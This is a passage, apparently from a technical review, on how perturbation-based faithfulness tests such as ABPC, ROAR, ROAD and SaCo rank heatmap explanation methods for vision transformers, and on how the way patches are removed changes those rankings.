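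In the four-patch model, insertion produces the scores 0, 0.5, 0.8, 0.95 and 1, which is the LeRF curve read from right to left. Insertion minus deletion then equals ABPC, but only if both halves of the test use the same replacement. Petsiuk and colleagues replaced deleted pixels with a constant colour but started insertion from a blurred copy of the picture, so their two curves don't share end points.

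Researchers also differ in how much of the picture they remove. Samek and colleagues stopped at 15.7 percent, which tests only the top of the ranking, whereas Chefer and colleagues measured the area between 10 and 90 percent. The stopping point can change which of two similar heatmaps ranks higher. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) compared heatmaps for a transformer that classifies breast MRI scans. Over the full curve, Grad-CAM and gradient attention rollout had the same deletion area, 0.336. Over the first 30 percent, gradient attention rollout was slightly ahead, with an area of 0.110 against Grad-CAM's 0.117.

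The output can be the class's raw score, its probability or the model's accuracy. Accuracy changes only when the model's top prediction changes. If removing a patch lowers the probability of "dog" from 0.9 to 0.5 and no other class overtakes it, the probability curve drops by 0.4 and the accuracy curve doesn't change. Probability also depends on the scores of the other classes. If a model with only two classes has raw scores of 3 for "dog" and 1 for "cat", the probability of "dog" is 0.88. If removing a patch raises the "cat" score to 3, the probability of "dog" falls to 0.5, although its own score hasn't changed.

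The last choice is the target class. A heatmap for the predicted class should explain the model's prediction, even when it is wrong, while one for the true class shows what supported the right answer, even if the model predicted another class. When the model is wrong, the true class may start with a probability of only 0.2, so its curve can't fall by more than that and the image has little influence on the average.

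Chefer and colleagues tested heatmaps for the predicted class and for the true class, measuring the area under the accuracy curve. With predicted-class heatmaps, the LRP-based method had areas of 54.2 percent for negative perturbation, where higher is better, and 17.0 percent for positive perturbation, where lower is better. With true-class heatmaps, it improved to 55.0 and 16.0 percent. One likely reason is that on a misclassified image, the predicted-class heatmap marks evidence for the wrong answer. Removing that evidence first can change the model's prediction to the right answer, which raises accuracy and so worsens the positive perturbation score.

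### The LRP-based method and AGCAM

The 2021 and 2024 studies whose localization rankings conflicted also ran the perturbation test on the same six methods, using ImageNet validation images. Chefer and colleagues measured accuracy, while Leem and Seo measured the probability of the true class. In the table below, the first three columns of figures are for the 2021 test with heatmaps for the predicted class, and the third is the first minus the second.

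| Method | LeRF area, 2021 | MoRF area, 2021 | Difference, 2021 | ABPC, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-based method | 0.542 | 0.170 | 0.371 | 0.340 |
| Attention Rollout | 0.531 | 0.201 | 0.330 | 0.269 |
| Partial LRP | 0.505 | 0.196 | 0.309 | 0.270 |
| Raw attention | 0.456 | 0.240 | 0.216 | 0.190 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.415 | 0.341 | 0.075 | 0.069 |
| Full LRP | 0.435 | 0.419 | 0.016 | 0.015 |

The two studies rank the methods in almost the same order. Only Attention Rollout and partial LRP swap places, and they were practically tied in the 2024 study. On this architecture, the differences between the two papers' procedures affected the perturbation ranking much less than the localization ranking.

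Full LRP's two perturbation areas in 2021 were almost equal, as one would expect from a random order. Its ABPC of 0.015 suggests that its ranking contained hardly any information about what this classifier used, which is another reason to distrust its high rank by IoU in 2024.

AGCAM ranked first in 2024 with an ABPC of 0.369. It beat the LRP-based method on both curves, with a LeRF area of 0.530 against 0.514 and a MoRF area of 0.161 against 0.174. Leem and Seo conclude that this "guarantees the better faithfulness and reliability" of AGCAM's explanations.

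Removing pixels in AGCAM's order separated the two curves by 0.029 more, on average, than removing them in the LRP-based method's order. This result applies only to one trained model and one way of removing pixels. It doesn't measure how close either ordering is to the best possible one, and the LRP-based method may still have the better ordering on many images. The test also uses only the order of the heatmap's values, so it can't show whether a patch twice as bright mattered twice as much.

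### BiCAM and other results from 2026

In 2026, Su and Luo reported an ABPC of 0.382 for BiCAM on ImageNet, compared with 0.369 for AGCAM. They set the 196 patches to zero one at a time. The whole gain comes from the LeRF curve, where BiCAM's area was 0.548 and AGCAM's was 0.530. BiCAM was slightly worse on the MoRF curve, at 0.165 against 0.161.

BiCAM's negative values may explain this pattern. Because of them, LeRF order removes patches that count against the class before neutral ones, so the class score may rise at first. AGCAM's map has no negative values, so it can't separate the two kinds of patch as clearly. MoRF order removes the opposing patches last, when the probability is usually already close to zero, so their exact order hardly matters.

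BiCAM's lead on ImageNet is small, and it isn't clear that all four methods went through the same procedure. Su and Luo's figures for AGCAM, the LRP-based method and Attention Rollout match Leem and Seo's to four decimal places, which suggests that Su and Luo copied them. Leem and Seo describe removing pixels one by one, whereas Su and Luo removed whole patches. However, Su and Luo report that BiCAM's advantage is statistically significant in a paired test, which would require scores for every method on every image.

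The evidence from pictures with several objects is stronger. On these pictures, BiCAM had an ABPC of 0.463 on VOC and 0.441 on COCO, compared with 0.427 and 0.414 for AGCAM. BiCAM did better on both perturbation curves in both datasets. Attention Rollout, which is class-agnostic, scored far lower, at 0.148 on VOC and 0.181 on COCO.

Buratti, Marchetti and colleagues (2026) made a larger comparison in *Gradient-Skipping Relevance Propagation for Efficient Explainability of Vision Transformers*. Their method, GradSkip, passes relevance back through the network like LRP but gives more weight to attention heads that are influential and focused. At each layer, it also estimates how much relevance should pass through the attention step and how much through the skip connection.

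The comparison covered eleven methods on 5,000 ImageNet images with ViT-Base, and each method's score was insertion minus deletion. When removed pixels were filled with the mean colour, GradSkip scored highest at 0.45, followed by MUTEX at 0.43 and TIS at 0.42. The LRP-based method scored 0.29. MUTEX and TIS build their heatmaps by masking parts of the input and rerunning the model, which is close to what the test does. GradSkip needs about one fourteenth as much computation as MUTEX.

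GradSkip's lead of 0.02 over MUTEX is smaller than the effect of changing its settings. Buratti and colleagues chose two parameters by running the same test on ImageNet validation images, and changing either could lower the score to between 0.32 and 0.42. They also tuned the competing methods, which makes the comparison fairer, but the lead would be more convincing on images not used for tuning.

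The comparison didn't include AGCAM or BiCAM, and GradSkip's 0.45 can't be compared directly with their 0.369 and 0.382. The LRP-based method scored 0.34 in the results with AGCAM and 0.29 in those with GradSkip, so the scales differ. GradSkip's large lead over the LRP-based method does show that much better orderings were available for ViT-Base, so AGCAM's margin of 0.029 over the same method is little evidence of how close AGCAM comes to the best.

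Poolpol and colleagues examined how much of a method's score comes from being class-specific. Their MRI classifier distinguishes scans with no lesion, a benign lesion and a malignant lesion. They removed patches by attention masking, which excludes a patch from the attention computation, so the patch needs no replacement. For each class-specific method, they made a class-agnostic version by averaging its maps over the three classes, using absolute gradients so that positive and negative contributions wouldn't cancel.

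| Method | Deletion area, class-specific | Deletion area, class-agnostic |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.336 | 0.475 |
| Gradient attention rollout | 0.336 | 0.409 |
| Attention Rollout | – | 0.413 |
| Random order | 0.512 | 0.512 |

Without class information, Grad-CAM kept only about a fifth of its advantage over the random order, and gradient attention rollout scored about the same as Attention Rollout. When a class-specific method beats a class-agnostic one, the class gradient may therefore explain more of the difference than the way the method traces information through the layers. This also applies to AGCAM, since Attention Rollout was one of the two main methods it was compared with.

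Grad-CAM did well here but had an ABPC of only 0.069 in Leem and Seo's test. The two tests used different models, images and removal methods, and probably different adaptations of Grad-CAM, so neither result establishes how good Grad-CAM is for vision transformers in general. The MRI study also had only 116 test scans, and its classifier was right on 57 percent of them.

### How the ranking depends on the model

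Changing only the model can reverse a ranking. Kibria and Lafond fine-tuned two vision transformers on the CUB-200 birds and scored Attention Rollout and a gradient-weighted rollout on each. They masked patches with the median colour of the training images and divided every curve by the model's original probability, so all curves start at 1.

| Model and method | MoRF area | LeRF area | Difference |
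|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, Attention Rollout | 0.120 | 0.782 | 0.662 |
| ViT-B/16, gradient-weighted rollout | 0.176 | 0.772 | 0.595 |
| ViT-L/16, Attention Rollout | 0.181 | 0.751 | 0.570 |
| ViT-L/16, gradient-weighted rollout | 0.143 | 0.769 | 0.626 |

Attention Rollout was better on both curves for the smaller model, while the gradient-weighted version was better on both for the larger one. The dataset and removal procedure were the same, so someone who tested only one model would have recommended a method that does worse on the other.

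The same dependence makes it risky to use the test to compare models. Samek and colleagues found that AOPC rose with accuracy as a network trained, and suggested using AOPC to assess networks. Kibria and Lafond similarly use the test to compare a ViT-B/16 trained only on labels with one that first learned to produce captions. With the gradient-weighted rollout, caption training lowered the MoRF area from 0.176 to 0.133. They interpreted this drop as a sign that the model depends more on the regions the heatmap marks, and that the heatmap is more faithful.

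But caption training also lowered the LeRF area, from 0.772 to 0.705, so ABPC fell from 0.595 to 0.572. With Attention Rollout it fell from 0.662 to 0.624. Another possible explanation is that the caption-trained model loses confidence more easily whichever patches are missing. A random-order curve for each model would help separate the two explanations, since it measures how the model reacts to missing patches without using a heatmap.

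## How the way of removing patches changes the result

In a perturbation test, the tester assumes that the class score falls because the classifier has lost evidence. But the tester has to fill the removed pixels with something, usually black, grey, noise or a blur. The filled picture may look unlike anything in the training data, and the score may fall for that reason.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, replaced a random 90 percent of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the mean colour. The accuracy of ResNet-50, a convolutional network, fell from 76.68 percent on the intact photographs to 0.5 percent on the damaged ones. New networks of the same design, trained on equally damaged photographs, reached 63.53 percent. The remaining pixels therefore still held most of the information needed for classification, and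 the first network failed mainly because it had not been trained on such photographs.

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) argue in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* that the usual objection to such tests needs a better argument. They point out that when one trained model's confidence drops, the cause is clear, because the tester replaced part of the input. A model trained on such inputs would be a different model. They object instead that a model's response to unfamiliar inputs depends on accidents such as its random starting weights, because training never taught it a response. Suppose a language model learns to rate single words as positive or negative, and a tester removes a word by replacing it with a blank symbol. The model's rating of the blank then affects every faithfulness score, although the model learned nothing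 about blanks.

### Does the damage cancel out?

A defender of the test can reply that it only compares heatmaps with each other. The test replaces the same number of pixels with the same filling for every method, so the damage should be equal and not change their ranking.

Removing patches can hide the differences between heatmaps even when the damage is equal, as Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) found in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*. They used LIME, which repeatedly switches off random sets of patches and fits a linear model to estimate each patch's contribution. For ResNet-50, they compared four rankings of the patches: LIME's ranking for that network, its ranking for a copy trained from different starting weights, its ranking for a vision transformer, and a random one. Blacking out the top-ranked patches changed the network's predictions at about the same rate for all four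 rankings.

The damage also depends on the shape of the removed areas. *Explaining through Transformer Input Sampling* (Englebert, Stassin and colleagues, 2023) tested heatmaps for ViT-Base on 5,000 ImageNet images with four ways of filling the removed areas. The paper's own method, TIS, gives each patch one value. Integrated gradients gives each pixel its own value, which produces scattered dots. The table shows insertion minus deletion, so higher is better.

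| Method | Mean colour | Black | Random values | Blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TIS | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| LRP-based method | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.17 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.38 |
| Attention Rollout | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 |

Integrated gradients moves from third place to first when the removed areas are filled with a blur, while the three methods that give one value per patch keep their order throughout. With the mean colour, integrated gradients had the best deletion score of the methods tested (0.08, against 0.10 for TIS) but the worst insertion score (0.19, against 0.52 for TIS). The shape of the holes would explain both results. A photograph quickly becomes unfamiliar when grey dots are scattered over it, and a grey canvas with scattered dots of the photograph is just as unfamiliar. In one example, a bird was still clearly visible after 50 steps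 of deletion in the order given by integrated gradients, whereas deletion in TIS's order had covered it.

Most heatmaps for vision transformers have one value per patch, which limits how much the holes left by removing patches can differ in shape. But removing the brightest patches still leaves many separate holes if the map has isolated bright spots, whereas a smoother map would leave one connected hole.

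Random order has the same weakness when used as a baseline. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) points out that random removal leaves isolated pixels, which lower the score by themselves, so the comparison with a compact heatmap is unfair. The paper adds a control that removes the heatmap's highest-ranked pixels in random order. If the heatmap's own order lowers the score no faster than this control, the test gives no evidence that the heatmap ranks those pixels correctly.

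### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues' remedy is called ROAR, for "remove and retrain". For each heatmap method, they proceed as follows:

1. Compute a heatmap for every training and test image.
2. Replace the highest-ranked pixels, for example the top 30 percent, with the mean colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images. Lower accuracy means a better heatmap.

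Hooker and colleagues used an artificial dataset with 16 inputs, only four of them informative, to show the benefit of retraining. They removed the inputs in the worst possible order, starting with the uninformative ones. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, as if the order were a good one, but with retraining it held until three quarters of the inputs were gone and the informative ones began to be removed.

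In ROAR tests on ImageNet and two other sets of photographs, plain gradients, integrated gradients and a third common method did worse than a random order at every level of removal. Only two of the variants that combine the heatmaps of several noisy copies of an image did much better than random. The tests also took a lot of computation, because they involved training five networks for each method and level.

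A more basic objection is that the retrained network isn't the one the heatmap was meant to explain. Suppose a classifier recognises boats by the water, and a faithful heatmap marks the water. If the water is removed, the retrained network can learn to recognise the boats themselves and be just as accurate, so ROAR would give the faithful heatmap a poor score. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge both the change of model and the redundant evidence, but reply that if accuracy does drop, the removed pixels very probably mattered to the original model too.

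Retraining also lets the new network learn from the shapes of the removed regions. In *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) trained a network to sort CIFAR-10 images into their ten classes using only these shapes, without pixel values. With regions selected by one heatmap method, the network classified almost 80 percent of images correctly, compared with 85 percent for a network trained on full images.

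They express the problem in terms of mutual information I, the number of bits that one quantity reveals about another. If C is the class, M the shape of the holes and x′ the filled image, then

I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′)

The left side limits the accuracy the new network can reach. The first term on the right is what the remaining pixels add once the shape is known, and the test should measure this term. The second term is what the shape reveals about the class, and the third is what the shape would add once the filled image is known.

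Suppose a network must tell whether an object is on the left or the right, with each side equally likely. If a heatmap covers the object exactly and the tester paints that region grey, the remaining pixels add 0 bits, but the region's shape reveals 1 bit. The third term is 0 because the grey hole is visible, so the total is 1 bit. The new network can therefore be right every time even though the object is gone, and a perfect heatmap gets the worst possible score. If the filling hid the hole completely, the third term would be 1 bit, the total would be 0, and the accuracy would be 50 percent.

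The shape of the removed area affects the result even when the area is chosen at random. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023; revised for a 2026 workshop) compared two kinds of random removal on the CUB-200 bird dataset. Retrained networks classified 62.0 percent of the birds correctly when 90 percent of each picture was removed as scattered pixels, but only 5.3 percent when the same share was removed as one rectangle. Neither kind of removal uses any information about a model, yet ROAR would rank the rectangle far higher. Without retraining, scattered holes can do extra damage because the network was not trained on pictures with such holes. Retraining corrects this, and neighbouring pixels then make up for much of what is missing.

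Song and colleagues also blurred existing heatmaps before running ROAR. This improved the score in 76 of 81 comparisons, although blurring can't add information about the model. This is weaker evidence of a flaw in ROAR than the random rectangles, because blurring can also legitimately improve the ranking by averaging out noise. The effect was inconclusive for Grad-CAM, whose maps are already coarse, and would probably be small for maps enlarged from a 14 by 14 grid, which are also coarse.

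### Estimating the missing pixels

Rong and colleagues' method, ROAD ("remove and debias"), tries to make the holes hard to see by replacing each missing pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours. Each direct neighbour has a weight of 1/6 and each diagonal one has a weight of 1/12. If the direct neighbours have the value 120 and the diagonal ones 60, the pixel gets 4 × 120/6 + 4 × 60/12 = 100. Where several neighbouring pixels are missing, ROAD solves the equations for all of them together. It then adds a little noise so that a network can't recognise the exact averages.

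Consistency improved greatly. Rong and colleagues ranked eight heatmap methods on CIFAR-10 and calculated rank correlations, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation.

| Rankings compared | Fixed colour | Estimated pixels |
|---|---|---|
| MoRF and LeRF, no retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| MoRF and LeRF, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| With and without retraining, MoRF | 0.15 | 0.84 |
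| With and without retraining, LeRF | 0.09 | 0.94 |

Once the removed pixels were filled in with estimates, retraining the model made little difference to the ranking of explanation methods, so ROAD leaves it out. Testing one method took 33 seconds instead of 65 minutes.

Consistent rankings can still be wrong, and Rong and colleagues note that perfect agreement between the two orders may not be desirable. Blurring a heatmap improved its ROAD score in 78 of Song and colleagues' 81 comparisons, so estimating the missing pixels doesn't stop the score from depending on the shape of the holes. Averaging neighbours works best for small holes. Across several missing 16-pixel patches, it produces a smooth smear that doesn't look like a photograph. If a classifier recognises boats by the water, filling a hole in the water with more water restores the evidence that the test was meant to remove.

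### Training the model on incomplete inputs

Hase and colleagues propose training the model that people will use on both complete and incomplete inputs. Each input appears twice in its training batch with the same label, once complete and once with random parts removed so that 5, 10, 20 or 50 percent remains. Unlike ROAR, this produces one model, which can be used both to make predictions and to test its explanations.

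After this training, removing random words reduced language models' accuracy by up to 22.9 percentage points less than before, while accuracy on complete texts fell by only 0.7 points. The training also reversed the order of two explanation methods, LIME and Anchors, on a task about whether one sentence follows from another. The test kept only the words each method ranked highest and measured how much confidence the model lost. The ordinary model lost more with LIME's words than with Anchors' (20.0 points against 11.9), but the retrained model lost less (27.1 against 31.0). Because both the model and its explanations had changed, the reversal can't be attributed to the test alone.

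This remedy doesn't help someone who has to explain an existing model. Random removal in training also doesn't reproduce the connected holes that a heatmap makes. *F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2024) addresses the second problem by fine-tuning a copy of the model on images with random parts missing, up to a fixed share. The test then removes a random part of the heatmap's region, never exceeding that share of the image. With a limit of 10 percent, a tester could remove at most 19 of 196 patches. If the heatmap's top region had 50 patches, the tester would remove a random 19 of them and repeat the draw.

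Zheng and colleagues checked their score by degrading an explanation method step by step with random noise, so they knew the correct ranking in advance. Their score recovered this ranking better than earlier ones did, and the ordinary removal test sometimes ranked completely random explanations above ones that matched the known answer. However, the score applies to the fine-tuned copy rather than the original model. A low limit on removal also leaves most of the picture in place, so the copy may still use duplicate evidence elsewhere.

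*Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) corrects the model's outputs without changing the model. If z is the list of class scores for an incomplete image, the corrected scores are Wz + b, where the matrix W and the vector b are chosen so that the corrected prediction matches the model's prediction for the complete image. For example, if black patches always add 3 to the score for "crossword puzzle", b can subtract 3. The correction takes little compute, but it is the same for every image and uses only the final scores, so it can't recover information that the filling disrupted inside the model.

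### Leaving tokens out of the transformer

A vision transformer accepts any number of tokens, so the tester can remove patches more directly by dropping their tokens. The tester does this after adding the position vectors, so the remaining tokens keep their positions. Attention masking has the same effect on the class scores in a standard ViT. It sets the attention scores for the removed patches to a very large negative number, which makes their weights zero after softmax.

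Jain and colleagues compared this with blacking out patches on 10,000 ImageNet images. They used ViT-S, with 22 million parameters, and ResNet-50, with 26 million, and removed 16 by 16 pixel patches in random order, most salient first or least salient first. Both models were trained on the same images and tested with the same patches removed. ResNet-50 changed its predictions quickly, even when the least salient patches were removed first, and shifted towards a few classes such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". Once a quarter of the image was black, its new predictions were largely unrelated to the original ones. ViT-S kept its prediction much longer, and when it changed, it usually chose a related class.

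Dropping tokens also made the LIME comparison informative. ViT-S's predictions now changed fastest when tokens were dropped using the ranking computed for ViT-S itself, followed by the ranking for a copy with different starting weights. The ResNet's ranking and the random one had little effect.

The models in this comparison differ in both architecture and removal method. To separate the two, Jain and colleagues also tested ViT-S with patches blacked out. It again did much better than ResNet-50, and better still when tokens were dropped instead. Some of the advantage therefore comes from the transformer rather than the removal method.

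### The breast MRI study

A September 2026 breast MRI study by Poolpol and colleagues shows how much the way of removing patches can change the result for the same model. Their three-class classifier processes a three-dimensional scan as a series of slices. DINOv3, a pretrained vision transformer, turns each slice into features, and a second transformer combines the slices. Poolpol and colleagues trained the classifier on 792 samples.

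The study examined seven heatmap methods: last-layer attention, Attention Rollout, gradient attention rollout, Grad-CAM, and three relatives of Grad-CAM that also use class gradients (Grad-SAM, GMAR and HiResCAM). For the five class-specific methods, it compared removing patches by filling them with black, white or the scan's lowest intensity, and by attention masking. The black and white values were far outside the test scans' intensity range. The table gives deletion areas, so lower is better.

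| Order of removal | Black | White | Lowest intensity | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Gradient attention rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.373 | 0.377 | 0.412 |
| GMAR | 0.355 | 0.369 | 0.376 | 0.412 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |

With black filling, the best method beats the random order by only 0.009, and HiResCAM is slightly worse than random. With attention masking, the best methods beat the random order by 0.176. The gap widens almost entirely because the random order's area rises from 0.355 to 0.512, while the best methods' areas hardly change.

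A classifier that gave the same three probabilities for every scan would average 1/3 over the three classes, because the probabilities add up to 1. When removed patches are turned black, the random order's 0.355 is close to that. This suggests that a few black patches are enough to make this classifier stop responding to the rest of the scan, after which the order of removal hardly matters.

Poolpol and colleagues conclude that methods perform about as well as random removal when patches are filled with a fixed intensity, probably because the filled scans are so unnatural. Their figures support this for black but not for white, where Grad-CAM leads the random order by 0.077. They also stress that the ranking of methods depends on how patches are removed. But the differences between the best methods are tiny. Gradient attention rollout leads by 0.001 with black, Grad-CAM leads by 0.004 with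 the lowest intensity, and their confidence intervals overlap widely. The stronger result is that the filling can make a useful ranking of patches look no better than a random one.

The study's second finding, that Grad-CAM and gradient attention rollout get much of their lead in deletion from class information, also holds for insertion. Averaging the maps over the classes lowered Grad-CAM's insertion score from 0.637 to 0.528 and that of gradient attention rollout from 0.621 to 0.537. Both then scored below Attention Rollout (0.565) and last-layer attention (0.562), but above the random order (0.505).

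In deletion, the averaged maps for Grad-SAM, GMAR and HiResCAM scored almost as well as the originals, and Grad-SAM improved slightly, from 0.412 to 0.403. Either these methods' maps differ little between classes, or the differences have little to do with what this classifier used. The comparison can't isolate the effect of class information, though, because the averaged maps also use absolute gradients where the originals discard negative ones.

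The study covers one task and one weak classifier. Poolpol and colleagues argue that an explanation should be faithful to a model regardless of the model's accuracy. That is right in principle, but when a classifier starts with low confidence, its confidence has less room to fall. The test set also has only 116 samples, so the margins of error are wide. They report two different deletion areas for GMAR under attention masking, 0.412 and 0.445, so the ranking of the weaker methods is uncertain.

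They prefer attention masking partly because it separates the methods more clearly. Clear separation is useful, but a test can separate methods for the wrong reason, as happened with the scattered dots of integrated gradients. The better argument for attention masking is that it adds nothing artificial to the scan.

### Whether attention masking solves the problem

A ViT trained only on complete images has always received 197 tokens, so a picture with 20 patches left is unfamiliar too. Softmax makes the effect easy to calculate for the first layer. If a token gave a total weight r to the patches that are now missing, each remaining weight becomes

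A′(i, j) = A(i, j) / (1 − r)

Suppose the [CLS] token gave 70 percent of its attention to the removed patches and 6 percent to one that remains. After masking, that remaining patch gets 0.06 / 0.3 = 20 percent. Attention masking therefore amplifies the remaining patches as well as removing the others, and the altered tokens then change the attention scores in later layers.

Researchers disagree about how serious this is. Kang and colleagues, citing Jain and colleagues' results, state that an image with a dropped token stays within the model's natural input space. That is plausible for their test, which drops one token out of 196, but a full perturbation curve drops tokens until none are left. *Learning to Estimate Shapley Values with Vision Transformers* (2022) treats images with masked patches as unlike the training data and recommends training or fine-tuning the model with random masking.

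Jain and colleagues' retraining experiment is the most direct evidence about vision transformers. They trained new versions of ResNet-50 and ViT-S with half of the patches missing. ResNet-50 then kept its predictions much longer as patches were removed, but ViT-S behaved about the same as before. Comparisons of the LIME rankings also gave much the same results as without retraining. Short sequences seem to have caused ViT-S little trouble. But they counted changed predictions, and class probabilities can shift a good deal before the top prediction changes.

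The evidence from language models is less favourable to attention masking. In Hase and colleagues' tests, it was one of the two least harmful ways of removing words from an ordinary model's input. But training on incomplete texts still made models much more robust, whichever method removed the words, so attention masking had reduced the problem without eliminating it. The problem may be smaller for images because neighbouring patches repeat so much information.

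A tester can check whether short sequences affect the ranking by fine-tuning a copy of the ViT on randomly masked images, then running the perturbation test on both versions with the same heatmaps. If the ranking stays the same, short sequences probably didn't determine it. For text models, *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) adds a statistical test of whether the masked inputs still resemble what the model saw in training.

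Such a check matters most when the leading methods are close. On ImageNet, BiCAM led AGCAM by 0.013 in ABPC, in a test that set the removed patches to zero. In the MRI study, changing only what replaced the removed patches changed Grad-CAM's deletion area by 0.024.

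## What removal in rank order does not show

Even if a tester could remove patches without side effects, the perturbation test would use a heatmap's values only to rank the patches.

In the additive model used earlier, the four patches contribute 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05 to the class score. One heatmap gives the patches exactly these values, and another gives them 0.97, 0.02, 0.007 and 0.003. Both rank the patches in the same order, so both produce the same curves and an ABPC of 0.30. But a viewer of the second heatmap would think that one patch accounts for nearly all of the score, when it accounts for half.

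Whether this matters depends on how people read the map. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, point out that a list of importance values doesn't fix its own meaning. A reader can take the values as predictions of how much the score will change, as a ranking, or as a way of picking out a few important features. Removal in rank order doesn't test the first reading. Two other scores do:

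- **Infidelity** adds up the heat on the removed patches, treats the sum as a prediction of the drop in the class score, and averages the squared error. If the tester removes single patches, the first map's error is 0 and the second's is 0.08.
- **Faithfulness correlation** measures how closely the summed heat and the drop rise and fall together. For single patches it is 1 for the first map and 0.86 for the second.

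Infidelity only makes sense if a heatmap's values are in the same units as the class score. Doubling every value in the first map raises its error to 0.09, above the lopsided map's. Most heatmaps for vision transformers are not in those units, and rescaling them to run from 0 to 1 changes their infidelity but not the correlation.

### SaCo

In *On the Faithfulness of Vision Transformer Explanations*, Wu, Kang and colleagues (2024) proposed the Salience-guided Faithfulness Coefficient (SaCo), a score meant to take the salience values into account. They also object to removing regions cumulatively. In one of their examples, the most salient tenth of the pixels lies on an elephant and the least salient tenth on the sky. MoRF removes the sky only after everything else has gone, so the curve never compares the effect of removing the sky with that of removing the elephant.

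SaCo removes each group of pixels separately:

1. Sort the pixels by heat and divide them into K groups of equal size, for example ten.
2. Add up the heat in each group G to get s(G).
3. Replace one group with the image's mean value, leave the rest of the picture intact, and record the drop d(G) in the probability of the predicted class. Do this for every group.
4. Compare the groups in pairs. If the hotter group caused at least as large a drop as the cooler one, add the difference in their heat to the total. Otherwise, subtract it.
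5. Divide the total by the sum of all the differences.

If the groups are numbered from hottest to coldest, then

SaCo = Σ c(i, j) · (s(Gᵢ) − s(Gⱼ)) / Σ (s(Gᵢ) − s(Gⱼ))

where both sums run over all pairs with i < j, and c(i, j) is 1 if d(Gᵢ) ≥ d(Gⱼ) and −1 otherwise. Ten groups make 45 pairs. The score runs from −1 to 1.

The four-patch model, with one patch per group, shows the effect of the weighting. The first column gives the values for the patches that contribute 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05, in that order.

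| Heatmap values | ABPC | SaCo |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.15, 0.05 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| 0.97, 0.02, 0.007, 0.003 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| 0.3, 0.5, 0.15, 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.73 |
| 0.02, 0.97, 0.007, 0.003 | 0.22 | 0.35 |
| 0.97, 0.003, 0.007, 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.98 |

The third and fourth maps both swap the top two patches. They have the same ABPC, but SaCo is much lower for the map that puts nearly all its heat on the wrong patch. The last map ranks the top patch correctly but reverses the order of the other three, which all have hardly any heat. This reversal lowers its ABPC by two thirds but barely lowers its SaCo.

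However, the first two maps both have a perfect SaCo, because the heat values affect the score only when the order is wrong somewhere. Wu and colleagues say that a larger difference in heat should go with a larger difference in effect, but their score doesn't test this because it records only which of two groups had the larger effect, not how much larger it was.

### Random heatmaps as a baseline

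Wu and colleagues tested ten heatmap methods on three vision transformers (ViT-Base, ViT-Large and DeiT-Base) and three sets of images, including ImageNet. They added a "method" that gives every pixel a random value. Besides SaCo, they calculated four older scores. Three of these remove the most relevant pixels first, and the fourth removes the least relevant first. (They call the fourth "comprehensiveness", a name that Shanklin and colleagues use for removing the most relevant features.)

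On the older scores, the random maps did about as well as many real methods, and in some comparisons they beat partial LRP, the LRP-based method, and ATTCAT ("attentive class activation tokens", 2022). On SaCo, the random maps scored close to 0 on all three sets of images, while most real methods scored above 0.

In one example, Wu and colleagues removed pixels cumulatively from a photograph of a linnet, a small bird, in the order given separately for the LRP-based method, raw attention and a random map. In all three cases, ViT-Base had lost more than 0.9 of its confidence by the time 30 percent of the pixels were gone, and its confidence stayed that low, so all three maps had a high AOPC. When the ten groups of pixels were removed separately, the drops in confidence closely followed the heat for the LRP-based method but were nearly equal for the random map.

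The older scores also gave conflicting results. Integrated gradients ranked best on all three scores based on removing the most relevant pixels first (MoRF), but worst on the one based on removing the least relevant pixels first (LeRF). Integrated gradients and random maps both leave scattered holes, which probably explains much of this, because such holes improve a MoRF score and worsen a LeRF score.

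A defender of ABPC can reply that, unlike the four older scores, it subtracts one order from the other, and random maps average 0 on it too. *ViT-CX* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2023) compares twelve methods on ViT-Base by deletion and insertion, and its results support this reply. Integrated gradients had the fourth-best deletion area (0.184) but the worst insertion area (0.263). Its insertion minus deletion is 0.08, the lowest of the twelve, against 0.34 for the LRP-based method. The random-map result is a good reason not to rely on a single curve, but it doesn't count against the ABPC comparisons of AGCAM and BiCAM.

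Subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score doesn't remove every distortion. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) tested this on a convolutional network with 12 heatmap methods and 10 ways of filling the removed pixels. The ranking by insertion minus deletion changed with the filling as much as the rankings by either score alone. Averaging 0 for random maps is therefore a minimum requirement for a score and doesn't make its ranking of the real methods reliable.

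Some tests fail even this requirement. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) examines a test that crops the image to the smallest rectangle containing a map's highest-scoring pixels and checks whether the classifier's prediction stays the same. Random maps did about as well as real ones on every model except the vision transformer. This is unsurprising, because the smallest rectangle around thousands of randomly scattered pixels covers nearly the whole image.

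### How much SaCo adds

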